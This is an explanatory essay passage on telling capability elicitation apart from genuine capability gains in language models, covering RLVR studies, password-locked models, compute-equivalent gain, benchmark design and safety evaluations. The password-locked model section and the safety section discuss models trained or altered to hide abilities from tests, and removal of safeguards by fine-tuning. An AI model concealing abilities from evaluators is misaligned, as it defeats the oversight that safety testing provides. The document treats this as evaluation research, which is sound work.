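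Cai and colleagues used this idea to design a training method. In each of three rounds, they had a model attempt each problem 256 times to find the limits of its ability, trained it on 20 worked solutions from a teacher model, and then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher's solutions added outside information, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation as well as their critics' case.

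Researchers can also read the same numbers in opposite ways. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter model during RLVR on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, although Yue and colleagues' critics look for a rise in pass@256 as evidence of a capability gain. The pass@256 rise amounts to three of 128 problems, so it could be chance. Bangera and Gupta also took their first measurement 200 steps into training, so they did not compare the trained model with the model before RLVR.

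Their other evidence is more informative. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the network's internal vectors. The classifiers worked about equally well at every stage of the network's training, so its internal representation of those errors had hardly changed.

Part of this dispute is about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability, and more sampling cannot settle that. If a prompt raises a model's score on single attempts, that is weak evidence of a capability gain, because even training that changes the weights can raise that score without increasing the number of problems the model can solve.

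### Light fine-tuning

Prompting can miss an ability that is present in the weights. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied this by training models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then trying to recover the abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough, even when they came from a narrow part of the subject. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

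This check works because a few examples cannot teach a whole subject. If a model fails at chemistry, but does well on very different chemistry problems after being fine-tuned on 20 solved ones, most of the knowledge must already have been in its weights. Because fine-tuning changes the model, the result shows what prompting missed but doesn't measure what prompts can achieve.

But a model can sometimes learn something new from a few examples. Cai and colleagues also used just 20 solutions per round, and describe the effect as adding new reasoning patterns. Researchers knew that the password-locked models had the ability because they had hidden it themselves. An ordinary model may have only part of an ability, and then nobody can say exactly how much the examples recovered and how much the model learned from them. Testing on problems that need different facts and methods from those in the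 demonstrations reduces this ambiguity.

If the model still fails after many attempts and light fine-tuning, the case that it lacks the ability is much stronger. Most users cannot run this check on a commercial model, because they lack its weights and can fine-tune it only if the provider offers that service.

### Removing the information but keeping the form

A prompt can help through its content or its form. For example, a long list of rules can make the model work more carefully, whatever the rules are. To separate these effects, a researcher can write a control version with the same headings, length and tone, but with facts irrelevant to the task.

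Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks without an AGENTS.md file, 53% with the control version and 65% with the real file. The file's form then accounts for about 3 points of the gain and its content for the other 12. The control should contain irrelevant statements rather than false ones, since a wrong test command could lower the control's score and make the real file look better than it is.

Earlier experiments with such controls gave mixed results. Irrelevant text did not help Sha and colleagues' models on tasks with invented rules, but random labels on examples worked almost as well as correct ones. SkillsBench had no such control, so we can't separate the effects of form and content in its results.

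Even if the content matters, the model may already have had it. One way to check is to ask the model about it directly, in several wordings. If the model can explain the statistical method in the flood-risk skill and when to use it, the skill worked largely as a reminder, which is elicitation. If it cannot answer, as with a private project's release branch, the text adds missing information.

### Equal budgets

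A new prompt or harness may also help by making the model do more computing for each answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated this increase for some well-known techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting used up to 10 times as much computing, LATS (an agent that searches through many possible actions) used about 80 times as much, and generating 100 solutions and rating each one used 200 times as much.

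A fair comparison gives the baseline the same number of tokens and attempts as the technique being tested. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues did this for automatic harness search, five independent attempts with the original harness did better than the search. A technique that still does better on an equal budget is using that budget more effectively. If it does better only because it uses more tokens or attempts, users may still benefit, but they could get a similar gain by running more attempts with the baseline.

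Two versions with the same token limit may use different numbers of tokens. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, a post about agents working within a fixed budget, reports that as the budget grew, agents used more in total but a smaller share of what was available. A comparison should therefore report how many tokens each version used as well as how many it was allowed.

The rule for choosing a final answer must also be the same for both versions. If one version succeeds when any of its five attempts is right, while the other has to submit a single answer, the first has a large advantage unrelated to its prompt.

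### Prompts, tools and training on GPT-4

An early study by METR (2024) compared how much GPT-4 improved from training and from harness changes. It used 195 agent tasks in 12 groups, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions with web access. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, and success rates had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the results much.

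In a simple harness, GPT-4 with only pretraining solved 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had also post-trained, solved 30% in the same harness, a gain that METR reports as 26 percentage points before rounding. METR also improved the prompts, tools and message format, and added a second model that rated eight possible actions at each step. Together, these changes raised the score to 38%, but the further 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

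The two gains are not fully comparable. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and more work might have raised its score and reduced the 26-point gain. The model that rated the actions was a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4, so even the 8-point gain did not come entirely from a fixed model. METR also left out some groups of tasks on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent never succeeded, which could have exaggerated the differences between agents.

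The study also found that two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple harness with the same model. A poor harness can therefore hide much of what a model can do, even if improving on a reasonable one adds little. GPT-4 is now very old, but METR (2026) also found that elaborate commercial harnesses had no clear advantage with newer models.

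### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten extra points on one benchmark may be a much larger improvement than ten on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). If a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ reaches a certain score with a new technique, and a model without the technique would need $C'$ to reach the same score, then

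$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

For example, they used results from Google's PaLM models on GSM8K. Chain-of-thought prompting helped the model with 62 billion parameters more than scaling it up to 540 billion did. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Both models trained on 780 billion tokens, so the ratio is

$$\frac{540 \times 780}{62 \times 780} \approx 9$$

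On this benchmark, the prompt was worth at least about nine times as much training compute, and it required no training at all.

This figure is inflated because the larger PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size, which made it weaker than it should have been. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting with more recent models. The effect of prompting also depends heavily on the benchmark. Adding solved examples to a GPT-3 prompt had a CEG of more than 26 on one benchmark and about 2 on two others.

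A high compute-equivalent gain (CEG) may only mean that extra training helps very little. In one case from Davidson and colleagues, 200 times as much training compute raised a score by 20 points, so a technique that added 8 points had a CEG of $200^{8/20}$, or about 8. If the extra compute had raised the score by only 4 points, the same technique would have had a CEG of $200^{8/4}$, or 40,000. For one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, this method gave a CEG of 1.2 million, a figure that Davidson and colleagues themselves doubt.

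CEG is undefined when a model cannot do the task without the technique. No amount of training lets a bare language model browse the web, so there is no $C'$ to calculate. These are the clearest cases of a technique raising the system's limit. CEG therefore measures the size of a gain but cannot distinguish elicitation from new capability.

Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment with SaferAI, tried to use CEG to forecast how much such techniques will add over time. They concluded that there was too little data and recommended running experiments directly on dangerous abilities.

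### Designing a comparison

Many of the studies in earlier sections could not detect the effects they were looking for. Good design can prevent this, and the first step is to run both versions on the same tasks. Suppose the true success rate is 50% without a new AGENTS.md file and 60% with it. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 380 tasks per version. With the same tasks for both, only those on which the results differ matter. If 15% of tasks succeed only with the file and 5% only without it, the number needed is

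$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.15+0.05-0.10^2)}{0.10^2} \approx 150$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. Khatri's simulation gives a similar range, 120 to 200 tasks for a 10-point difference.

Repeating each task appears to help considerably, although Khatri concludes that it barely does. In the simulation, with 17 tasks and a true difference of 15 points, increasing the repeats from three to ten raised the chance of detecting the difference from 13% to 58%. Adding tasks is still better, because repeats cannot show whether a result holds for other tasks.

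The tasks should be of middling difficulty, because a small improvement won't show up on a task that an agent always solves or always fails. Difficulty depends on the agent. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were of middling difficulty for only one of the two agents, so researchers have to screen tasks separately for each agent.

However, screening out every task with no successes also removes the tasks that could reveal a capability gain. A researcher who wants to measure both effects needs one set of tasks with middling success rates, to measure changes in reliability, and another set that the old version failed in a large number of attempts. A task with a 2% success rate fails ten times in a row 82% of the time, so the second set may include tasks that the model can occasionally solve with the old prompt. It therefore requires fresh attempts with both versions.

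Researchers should also test several wordings of each version and put equal effort into both versions. Otherwise, the new prompt may beat the old one mainly because it was tuned more carefully. If researchers pick the best wording, they should choose it using tasks that are not in the final test. Reading some of the failures also helps, because scoring software that misreads answers can create an apparent gain.

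Normalized gain helps with comparing results from different starting points. It is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that a change closes:

$$g = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{100 - \text{old score}}$$

Normalized gain is the share of the gap between the original score and 100% that an improvement closes. A rise from 40% to 55% closes 15 of 60 points, or 25% of the gap. The average gain from skills in SkillsBench, from 33.9% to 50.5%, also closes 25%. A rise from 90% to 95% closes 50%, although it is only five points, so normalized gain magnifies noise near the top of the scale. A score of 100% may also not be possible if some of the test's reference answers are wrong. Reporting normalized gain next to the raw scores avoids most of these problems.

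### Elicitation in safety evaluations

Safety evaluators test whether a model could help someone do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. A low score after little effort at elicitation does not show that the model lacks this ability, so it does not support a developer's argument that the model needs no extra safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that people who obtain a model's weights can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that someone may discover a better elicitation technique after the model's release. The paper cites a case in which tools, chain-of-thought prompting and other techniques improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. Careful elicitation can also reveal whether someone has altered a model to fail tests of an ability it still has, much like a password-locked model.

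For an evaluator, whether a gain is elicitation or new capability often matters less than whether an attacker could achieve it. A 2% success rate is dangerous if the attacker can quickly make hundreds of attempts and see which one worked, but less so if each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work.

Evaluators therefore try to match the effort of a motivated attacker, though it is unclear when they should stop. They could put in more effort than any likely attacker would, but Google DeepMind's paper describes this as too cautious and a poor use of resources. The paper leaves open how much effort is right.

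A partial solution is a safety buffer, which triggers protective measures before a model reaches the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available techniques and still treating the result as a lower bound. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached the warning level if it passed at least half the tasks. Developers can also define the buffer as an amount of additional training compute or a number of months, so that they have time to prepare safeguards.

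Evaluators now check their own elicitation, as METR did in 2026 when it repeated its earlier tests of Claude Code and Codex with newer versions and a new set of tasks. If these commercial harnesses had done much better than the usual setup, METR's scores would have been underestimating the models. The check covered only two models and did not include fine-tuning, so it could not rule out that a determined attacker would get more out of them.
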